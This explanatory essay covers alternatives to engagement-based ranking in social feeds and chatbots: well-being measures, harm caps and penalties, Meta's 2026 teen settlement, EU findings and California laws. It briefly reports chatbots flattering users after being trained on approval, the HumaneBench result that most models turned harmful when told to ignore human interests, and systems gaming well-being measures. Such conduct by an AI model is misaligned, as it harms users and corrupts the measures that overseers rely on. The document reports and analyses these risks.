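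Ungruh and colleagues call for coordination among the groups involved but don't say whose view should prevail. It seems sensible to ask each person about what they can observe. An 11-year-old could report what upset her, a parent could report her bedtime, and a teacher could test her reading, while clinicians set the limits on content. Bad sleep or stalled reading should then count against the system even if the child is delighted with it. Her own view should count for more as she grows up, in line with the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which requires governments to give children's views weight according to their age and maturity.

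### What chatbot developers say they want

Chatbot developers have published statements of the behaviour they want from their models, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company intends to optimize replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" allows OpenAI to train for longer conversations that it considers good for the user, so the commitment depends on how well the company can tell good conversations from bad ones.

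Anthropic's constitution for its chatbot Claude says that Claude should not flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance, and that it should be engaging only in the way a trusted person who cares about us is. It allows reliance that the user would endorse on reflection. This test is hard to apply to a lonely 14-year-old, who may endorse her reliance completely.

Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. OpenAI also says that the *Model Spec* describes intended behaviour, not the details of training. A company could therefore sincerely hold such an aim and still reward its models for users' approval, which can make them flatter users, as happened with the GPT-4o update.

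Outsiders have begun to test whether chatbots put people's well-being before engagement. Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being* describes HumaneBench, a test in which the Silicon Valley group Building Humane Technology gave 15 models 800 prompts about topics such as body image and unhealthy attachment. Built In reports that the group judged the models by eight principles, including respect for users' attention.

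The models behaved acceptably under normal conditions, and many scored higher when told to put humane principles first. But 67% became harmful after a simple instruction to ignore human interests, according to ForkLog. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 still behaved well after that instruction. These results date from November 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much newer models.

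The hostile instruction makes HumaneBench a useful test of what could happen when another business builds an app on one of these models and tells it to keep users talking. It reveals less about what the models' developers trained for. Each test is a single exchange, so it can't show dependence growing over months. The benchmark's developer acknowledges the need for longer tests in *The measurement problem we can't ignore*, which mentions a proposal to simulate a year of conversations with different types of user.

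### Gaming a better measure

Any measure can become less informative once a system trains on it. A chatbot rewarded whenever users say they feel better may learn to flatter them just before they answer. Some users also game these measures by reporting or blocking posts that they merely want to bury. In response, platforms have limited how much reports and blocks count.

Some measures are much harder to game than others, however. Software can increase the time a child spends on it by keeping her tapping, but it has to teach her something to raise her score on an unfamiliar reading test a month later. The disadvantage is that the developer must wait a month for each result.

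A firm can also keep one measure out of training and use it as a check. Suppose it trains a feed on predicted survey answers and separately asks a random sample of users about their sleep and mood. If the survey answers improve by 0.2 SD while sleep and mood stay the same, the feed may have learned to raise survey scores without helping anyone. The check will gradually become less useful if managers keep launching whichever version does best on it. An outside body could guard against this by collecting the data and reporting the results only occasionally.

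### People who don't answer

Surveys may miss the people who most need help. Someone in a crisis is unlikely to fill in a questionnaire, and a platform can't easily survey someone who has left. Suppose 5% of users are in serious distress, and 10% of them answer a survey, compared with 40% of other users. Distressed users will make up only 1.3% of respondents, about a quarter of their true share.

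If the firm knew these response rates, it could count each distressed person's answer four times. But the few distressed people who answer may be doing better than those who don't, and weighting can't correct for that. The firm would have to reach more people in other ways. The Molly Rose Foundation, for example, surveyed pupils in class, where a child who would have dismissed a pop-up question was more likely to take part.

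Engagement data cover nearly everyone who uses a service, but a small fraction of users accounts for most of the clicks and comments. A random survey gives those users' habits less weight. The firm can use the engagement data to check whether people who ignored the survey behave differently from those who answered, for example by being online at three in the morning. If they do, the firm shouldn't take the survey's average as reassurance.

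### Paternalism

A company that chooses how to measure what is good for people may substitute its own judgement for theirs. Anthropic says that Claude should treat users like "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". OpenAI likewise argues that it would be deciding moral questions for everyone if its models followed only instructions that fit its view of what is good for society.

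This is a serious objection to rankings like the ones Stray and colleagues tested. Their participants had agreed to an experiment, but the users of a platform that adopted such a ranking might never have agreed to it. Those users would feel slightly warmer toward their political opponents and have a slightly worse time online. The platform could defend this result as good for the country, but not as what its users wanted.

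But engagement isn't neutral either. Employees at X decided that a reply should count ten times as much as a like, and users had no say. Cooper and Arnao, of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, point out that a few advertising-funded companies dominate social media, so people may stay on a platform they dislike because everyone they know is there. If so, their continued use is weak evidence that they accept how the platform ranks their feed.

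Cooper and Arnao also blame weak competition for platforms' failure to adopt better rankings, but that can be only part of the explanation. Facebook and YouTube found that quality scores made users more active in the long run, which gives even a monopolist a reason to use them. And when TikTok became a serious competitor, it still targeted engagement but predicted it better. Cooper and Arnao reply that TikTok also depends on advertisers, so it has the same incentives as its competitors.

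For a competent adult, the least paternalistic substitute for engagement is to ask what she wants and rank by her answer, even if she wants celebrity quarrels. If she asks for fewer of them but keeps clicking on them, ranking by her request respects her judgement at least as much as ranking by her clicks. Adults already make such decisions for a nine-year-old about bedtime and schoolwork, and hardly anyone objects in principle.

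An adult who becomes severely depressed and wants her feed left alone is a harder case. Some countries let psychiatric patients record, while they are well, how they want to be treated in a later crisis. A platform could similarly ask users in advance what their feed should do if they begin watching videos about self-harm every night. The platform would then be acting on the user's own judgement, though it would need to recognize the change and she would need to have considered the possibility beforehand. A child who has never known what it is like to use a feed less can't give such instructions, so an adult would still have to decide for her.

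## Keeping the target and limiting what it can do

A firm can also keep engagement as its target and limit what the system may do to raise it. The firm then only has to decide what to prevent, such as long runs of dieting videos or scrolling at two in the morning. People who disagree about what is good for a teenager may still agree on these limits.

### A cap or a penalty

Engineers can write such a limit as a cap:

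maximize engagement, provided that harm ≤ c

or as a penalty:

maximize engagement − λ × harm

With a penalty, a change that increases harm can still improve the overall score if it adds enough engagement, and λ sets how much is enough. A cap rules out harm above c regardless of engagement. Penalties are easier to train on, so engineers often enforce a cap by raising λ until the measured harm falls below c.

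Either version can fail a minority if the firm measures harm as an average. Suppose a platform has 1,000 users, of whom 20 have an eating disorder, and the cap is an average of one harmful post per user per day. The numbers are invented:

| Ranking | Harmful posts a day, the 980 | Harmful posts a day, the 20 | Average harmful posts | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1 | 30 | 1.58 | 60.0 |
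| Fewer for the majority | 0.4 | 30 | 0.99 | 59.9 |
| Fewer for the minority | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 59.2 |

The second and third rankings both meet the cap, and a system that maximizes engagement will choose the second. Most users hardly notice when the harmful posts are removed, so each of the 980 watches for only 0.1 minutes less. The 20 came back for those posts, and each of them watches for 40 minutes less a day without them.

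A penalty fails in the same way. Removing a harmful post reduces viewing by about 0.17 minutes in the majority's feeds and 1.38 minutes in the minority's. If the penalty per harmful post, λ, is between those two figures, the system will remove harmful posts from the feeds of people who were at little risk and leave the other 20 people's feeds unchanged.

The cap therefore has to apply to the vulnerable group, or to each user separately. A limit of two harmful posts a day per user would protect the 20 even if the firm didn't know who they were. It would also reduce overall viewing only slightly, because the group is small. The third ranking lowers average viewing by just over 1%. But the firm has to recognize the harmful posts, and Meta's screening tools mostly failed to do that in the company's study of teenagers.

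### When recommendations change what people want

A penalty can also fail because the system treats a user's tastes as fixed. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, study a recommender that never shows anything harmful. Harm occurs only when the user turns down its suggestions and finds something harmful for herself, perhaps on another site. The system maximizes

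score = P(click) − λ × P(harm)

P(harm) = (1 − P(click)) × h

where h is the chance that an item she picks for herself is harmful. Putting the second line into the first gives

score = (1 + λh) × P(click) − λh

If her tastes don't change, h is a constant, and the score rises with P(click) whatever the value of λ. The best policy is then to recommend whatever she is most likely to click on, as it would be without the penalty. A firm could truthfully announce that it had added a penalty for harm to its objective, even though its recommendations stayed the same.

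Chee and colleagues then let tastes move. At each step, a user's new tastes are a weighted average of her original tastes, her current ones and the item she has just chosen, so watching something makes her more likely to want similar things. Suppose a system can recommend fitness videos or cookery videos, and her click rates stay the same throughout:

| | Fitness | Cookery |
|---|---|---|
| P(click) | 0.80 | 0.75 |
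| h today | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| P(harm) today | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| h after some months | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| P(harm) after some months | 0.080 | 0.010 |

On today's figures, fitness videos get more clicks than cookery videos and do less harm. But after some months of fitness videos, she is much more likely to go looking for extreme diets. At λ = 1, the long-run score is 0.72 for fitness and 0.74 for cookery, so a system that maximised the long-run score would recommend cookery.

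Chee and colleagues prove that an obvious way of looking ahead can do arbitrarily badly, because it leaves λ out of every round of recommendations. That method finds the best recommendations for the user's current tastes, works out where her tastes would settle, and repeats. Their own method calculates how a small change in the recommendations would shift her eventual tastes, and adjusts the recommendations accordingly.

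The method was tested on film ratings. A film counted as harmful if parents' guides rated it "severe" in any category, such as violence or drugs. Across five genres, the method made harmful choices 15–31% less likely than a system that treated users' tastes as fixed, and it also got more clicks. The paper's headline improvement of 77% is relative to random recommendations, which no large platform uses.

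The tastes came from real ratings, but the model generated the users' reactions, so the results show that the method works if people behave as the model assumes. Three of the researchers worked at Meta. The assumption that a feed never recommends anything harmful is also optimistic, given what auditors have found on TikTok. If the feed does recommend harmful posts, a penalty has some effect even when users' tastes are fixed, but it still misses harmless-looking recommendations that lead users to harmful content.

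### What Meta agreed to

The most detailed limits on a real platform come from a lawsuit. In August 2026, during the second week of a trial in Oakland, California, Meta settled claims that it had designed Instagram and Facebook to hook young people and misled the public about the risks. The other parties to the settlement were 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Announces Landmark Settlement with Meta to Protect Kids*. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

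PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) goes through the terms of the consent judgment, the court order that makes the settlement binding. The table marks which of the terms affect how the feed chooses posts:

| Term, for users aged 13 to 17 | Who can change it | Affects the ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours a day across both apps | A parent can loosen it | No |
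| No access from midnight to 6am | On by default | No |
| Notice after 15 minutes of continuous use, pauses at 60 and 90 minutes a day | On by default | No |
| Like counts hidden | A parent can restore them | No, the system can still use likes |
| Autoplay off | Optional; a parent can require it | No |
| Chronological feed of accounts the teenager follows | Optional; a parent can require it | Yes, it replaces the ranking |
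| Interruption of repeated "sensitive aggregate content" | Meta's duty | Yes, it limits what the ranking can repeat |

The last term has had little publicity but comes closest to a cap on harm. It covers posts that are acceptable individually but harmful in large numbers, such as posts about weight loss, muscular bodies or living with distress. Meta says it already interrupts runs of these posts on Instagram, so the settlement may change little there. Meta must extend the measures to Facebook by late February 2027.

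The daily limit leaves the ranking model unchanged but affects which changes to the product are worth making. Without a limit, a change that keeps compulsive users watching for longer raises average time and wins its A/B test. If those users already reach the two-hour limit, the same change adds no time. The limit doesn't improve what users see in those two hours, though. Some of Amnesty International's accounts on TikTok reached videos about suicide in well under that time.

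Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count toward the limit. These exemptions let teenagers talk to their friends and watch a documentary, but they also give Meta a reason to move teenagers' viewing into long videos, where extra viewing still benefits the company. When a teenager reaches the limit, Meta isn't allowed to suggest messaging or a long video instead, but that rule doesn't stop it from promoting long videos earlier in the day.

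Reports of the settlement conflict on several points, including infinite scroll. *Attorney General Marshall Announces Historic Settlement with Meta Platforms Inc* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the pauses as a way to interrupt endless scrolling. In *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Jennifer King of Stanford University lists infinite scroll among the features that the settlement leaves alone. King is right about the design, because the feed will still have no end even though pauses will interrupt it.

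The sums differ as well. The exhibits to the judgment guarantee about $12.2 billion over ten years and allow for up to $17.2 billion. Most of the money that isn't guaranteed depends on whether Meta's rivals accept similar limits and payments. Meta's figure is $18 billion, which apparently includes a large award for Texas, according to PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. Texas was not among the states that had signed in August.

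An independent auditor will check whether Meta carries out the terms. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a group of people who have worked on platform safety, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the auditor must publish summaries, but these won't let outside researchers recalculate anything.

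Arturo Béjar, the former Facebook director who publicized Instagram's survey of bad experiences, wants Meta to be required to achieve results as well as install features, with someone else measuring the harm. That would make the settlement a cap on harm. As it stands, Meta could comply with every time limit while the share of 13-year-olds who see self-harm posts stayed the same. Instagram's survey could have supplied a starting figure and a target.

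It is too early to look for effects. Meta had until late December 2026 to introduce the pauses and the chronological option, and until late February 2027 for the time limits.

### Verdicts and court orders

Juries had already ruled against Meta twice that year. The Los Angeles verdict of March 2026 made Meta liable for $4.2 million and Google's parent company, Alphabet, for $1.8 million, according to Digiday's *In graphic detail*. Scientific American (2026) reports that both have appealed. The jury faulted specific design features, including infinite scroll and autoplay, and a failure to warn users.

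In New Mexico, a jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer law 75,000 times and imposed $375 million in penalties. In August a court there ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million to reduce the harm, and limited under-18s' accounts to 90 hours a month. That averages three hours a day, but a teenager could still spend nine hours a day on the app for ten days before reaching the monthly limit. A daily limit would prevent this.

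Section 230, a federal law, protects American platforms from liability for what their users post. The highest court in Massachusetts ruled in April 2026 that the law doesn't block the state's claims about the design of Meta's products. Meta's settlement leaves individuals and school districts free to pursue their own claims, and many are doing so in California's state courts and elsewhere. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, expects those lawsuits to continue. Damages make harmful features more expensive, somewhat like a penalty term, but the amount depends on which injured people sue and can prove what caused their injuries.

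### The European Commission's findings

European regulators have come closer to regulating the ranking itself. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their systems create and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce them. The European Commission, which enforces the act, has published three preliminary findings on engagement and addictive design.

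The first came in February 2026, when the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission thinks TikTok ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also considers TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss.

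In July the Commission reached much the same view of Instagram and Facebook. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (European Commission, 2026) proposes turning off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introducing effective breaks and making the recommender system "less engagement-oriented". It also says that Meta's parental controls work only for parents with the time and technical skill to understand them.

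The third finding, in November, was about what TikTok recommends. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission objects that the feed responds to interest in sadness, isolation or body image by supplying more of the same, which can harm minors and vulnerable adults in particular. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials called this EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender. In its July finding, the Commission had already asked Meta to rely less on engagement, but only as one of several design changes.

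The Commission hasn't said how much less engagement-oriented a recommender must become, or how to measure this. A platform could lower the weight on comments and raise the weight on viewing time, then argue with the Commission for years about whether that counts. A limit on how many body-image videos a feed may show in a row would be easier to check. But a general duty to reduce risk can cover harms that nobody has yet thought to list.

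None of these findings is final. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that TikTok called the February finding "categorically false and entirely meritless". If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. That would be about $11 billion for TikTok's parent, ByteDance, based on the $186 billion in sales it reportedly hoped for in 2025. Lawyers disagree about the Commission's powers. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) describes the legal basis of the case against Meta as contestable and the finding as largely strategic and symbolic. But Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, thinks the November finding has implications for other large platforms with similar feeds.

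### Laws on feeds and chatbots

California's SB 976, passed in 2024, forbids platforms to give minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The law defines this as a feed that selects posts using information about the user or her device, with exceptions such as accounts she follows and searches she makes. It therefore restricts the data used for ranking but allows engagement as a target. A platform could still show every child whatever holds most people's attention. That would probably protect a child whose interest in dieting the system would otherwise have detected, but it wouldn't improve the popular videos.

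SB 243, which California passed a year later, covers companion chatbots. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must take steps to prevent sexually explicit content, and at least every three hours of continuing use they must remind her to take a break and that she is talking to a machine. Like OpenAI's break reminders, these may never appear if she keeps starting new conversations.

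An early draft of SB 243 came closer to addressing the training target. It would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use or handing out rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed this before the bill passed. Another California bill, AB 1064, would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably do certain harmful things, such as optimizing engagement in a way that overrode the safety requirements. The bill put the constrained problem into legal form, since a company could pursue engagement only within the limits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 because he thought it was so broad that it might amount to a ban on minors' use of such chatbots. His concern was reasonable, since no developer can guarantee that a language model will never produce a harmful reply. A legal cap on how often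 harmful replies occur in an agreed test would be more practical than a requirement that they never occur.

### Whether limits work

The best evidence on chronological feeds comes from the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which Andrew Guess and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023. People with the chronological feed on Facebook saw less uncivil content but more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Using it for three months had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. The participants were adults and the main outcomes were political, so the experiment doesn't show whether a chronological feed would make a depressed teenager feel better. It does show that such a feed can let in bad material that the ranked one had filtered out. Meta's settlement allows for this by letting the company keep removing or demoting posts in the chronological feed for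 safety.

The experiment also assigned people to the feed, whereas Meta only has to offer it, with a prompt every 90 days. If 5% of teenagers on Instagram chose it and each cut their use by 10%, the same reduction as in the experiment, average use would fall by 0.5%. The teenagers who most need it may not be among that 5%.

Time limits vary widely in how well they work. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave some of about 2,000 American adults an optional tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. Over 12 weeks, it reduced their use of the most tempting apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. TikTok's one-hour default for teenagers, which they could get past by entering a passcode, reduced their average use only from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents that National Public Radio reported in 2024. The adults had volunteered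 for a study and chosen their own limits, while TikTok set the limit for the teenagers, who had not asked to cut down. TikTok's figures support the Commission's complaint that the company's tools are too easy to dismiss.

A short pause can do more than a reminder. David Grüning and colleagues (2023) studied 280 users of one sec, an app that makes people wait a few seconds before opening an app they want to use less, then asks whether they still want to open it. Users changed their minds 36% of the time. In a further experiment, the chance to back out had the largest effect, and the message on the screen had little. Kleinberg and colleagues' model would predict this if many of those visits began on impulse. But people who install such an app already want to use their phones less, which may not be true of a 14-year-old whom Meta interrupts after an hour.

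Government limits have a poor record in gaming. In 2019 China restricted minors to 90 minutes of online games on most days. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) examined billions of hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy play became less common afterwards. Their data didn't record players' ages, so the study could have missed a fall among children. Children could also have borrowed an adult's account. Meta has to look for this kind of evasion. It must match devices, phone numbers and email addresses to find a teenager's other accounts, and apply one allowance to all of them.

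The timing of a limit may matter as much as its length. The curfew that seemed to help British teenagers sleep began at 9pm. Meta's block starts at midnight, when a 13-year-old with school in the morning has already lost some sleep.

### Moving to other apps

Meta (2026) argues that its limits will be truly effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too. Meta has a commercial interest in this argument because it doesn't want to lose teenagers to its rivals, but there is evidence for it. Guess and colleagues found that people given Instagram's chronological feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. Australian children used messaging services and online games more after the law on under-16s took effect.

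A provision in the settlement is meant to deal with this. If TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat all come under equivalent rules, Meta's limits tighten to an hour a day per app, and its night block widens to 10pm–7am. Even then, a teenager could spend five hours a day on Instagram, Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat, with an hour on each. The night block would work better, because all five apps would close at the same time.

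A teenager whose feed has closed could still open a chatbot at midnight. The settlement provides for new competitors that might draw teenagers away, but it excludes products that are mainly AI chatbots. For a lonely teenager, a companion chatbot that is available all night may be the most likely substitute for the feed.

When users respond to a limit by moving to other services, the limit is less effective but still useful, because some of the time it frees will go to sleep, homework or friends. How many users leave depends on what the limit restricts. A cap on runs of dieting videos gives most users no reason to leave, because their feeds hardly change.

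### Lost benefits and parents

A time limit can cut off the conversations and revision videos that British teenagers missed during their trial. Meta's exemption for messages protects the conversations, but not short revision videos or the recommendations that help an isolated gay teenager find people like herself. Two hours a day still leaves time for a good deal of both, and a parent can allow more.

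Other critics think the settlement relies too much on parents. Meetali Jain, of the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, told Bansal and Hendrix that companies should make the product safe instead of leaving parents to police it. Her criticism is fair for the autoplay and feed settings, which stay as they are unless a teenager or parent changes them. EPIC, a privacy group, notes that parents can require either setting, but the teenagers most at risk may be those whose parents have the least time to do so. The criticism is weaker for the time limit and the night block, which apply even if no parent opens the settings. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, points out that settlements are compromises and rarely satisfy advocacy groups.

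### Age checks

Limits for minors require a platform to know who is a minor. Within a year, Meta must check the age of every user in the states covered. Any commercial method it uses must mistake no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults. Minors mistaken for adults would escape the limits.

These targets count teenagers whom Meta mistakes for adults, so the easiest way to meet them is to treat users as teenagers when their age is in doubt. Adults misclassified this way must then go through a further check or accept the restrictions. Some adults, such as a person seeking advice about an abusive partner, may also feel that proving their age means giving up anonymity. The settlement reduces this risk, but doesn't remove it, by limiting how Meta can use the data and how long it can keep it.

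The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that technology companies help fund, argued against broad rules in a 2024 report by Ash Johnson. Johnson argues that protecting children must be balanced against free speech, privacy and parents' rights, and that government, parents and companies should share the responsibility. Johnson proposes that phones and other devices include a "child flag" that parents can switch on and apps must respect, instead of requiring everyone to prove their age.

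This would spare adults from identifying themselves and let parents make one decision for many apps, but it would protect only children whose parents switch it on. Meta's settlement partly combines the two approaches, since Meta must use reliable age signals from Apple's and Google's systems as well as its own checks. A limit that applied to all users would need no age check. A two-hour daily limit for everyone would be hard to defend, but a cap on how many posts about self-harm a feed may show in a row would be much easier to defend, because few adults would miss the extra posts.

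### Free speech

In the United States, platforms argue that ranking posts is speech and that the First Amendment therefore restricts laws about feeds. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that a platform expresses itself when it applies its own standards to decide what to show, but left open whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. PPC Land reports that in August 2026 a federal judge ruled against Meta and TikTok in a case about California's rules for minors, finding that minors' algorithmic feeds are not protected speech.

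In 2025, a federal appeals court blocked SB 976's provision on hiding like counts because it singled out one kind of content, but let most of the law stand. Meta has now agreed to hide like counts from teenagers by default in 47 states. A company can agree to limits that a legislature might not be able to impose, which is one reason the strictest American rules come from a settlement.

The Supreme Court left open whether a feed that ranks purely by predicted engagement counts as speech. Such a feed has the weakest claim, because the platform expresses no view about what is worth seeing. Adding quality scores or demoting cruel posts gives the platform a stronger claim, which could have the odd result of helping it resist limits on the rest of its ranking. Most large feeds combine engagement predictions with judgements of this kind, so courts will have to decide whether a state can restrict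 the part that responds to a child's behaviour without restricting the part that reflects the platform's judgement.
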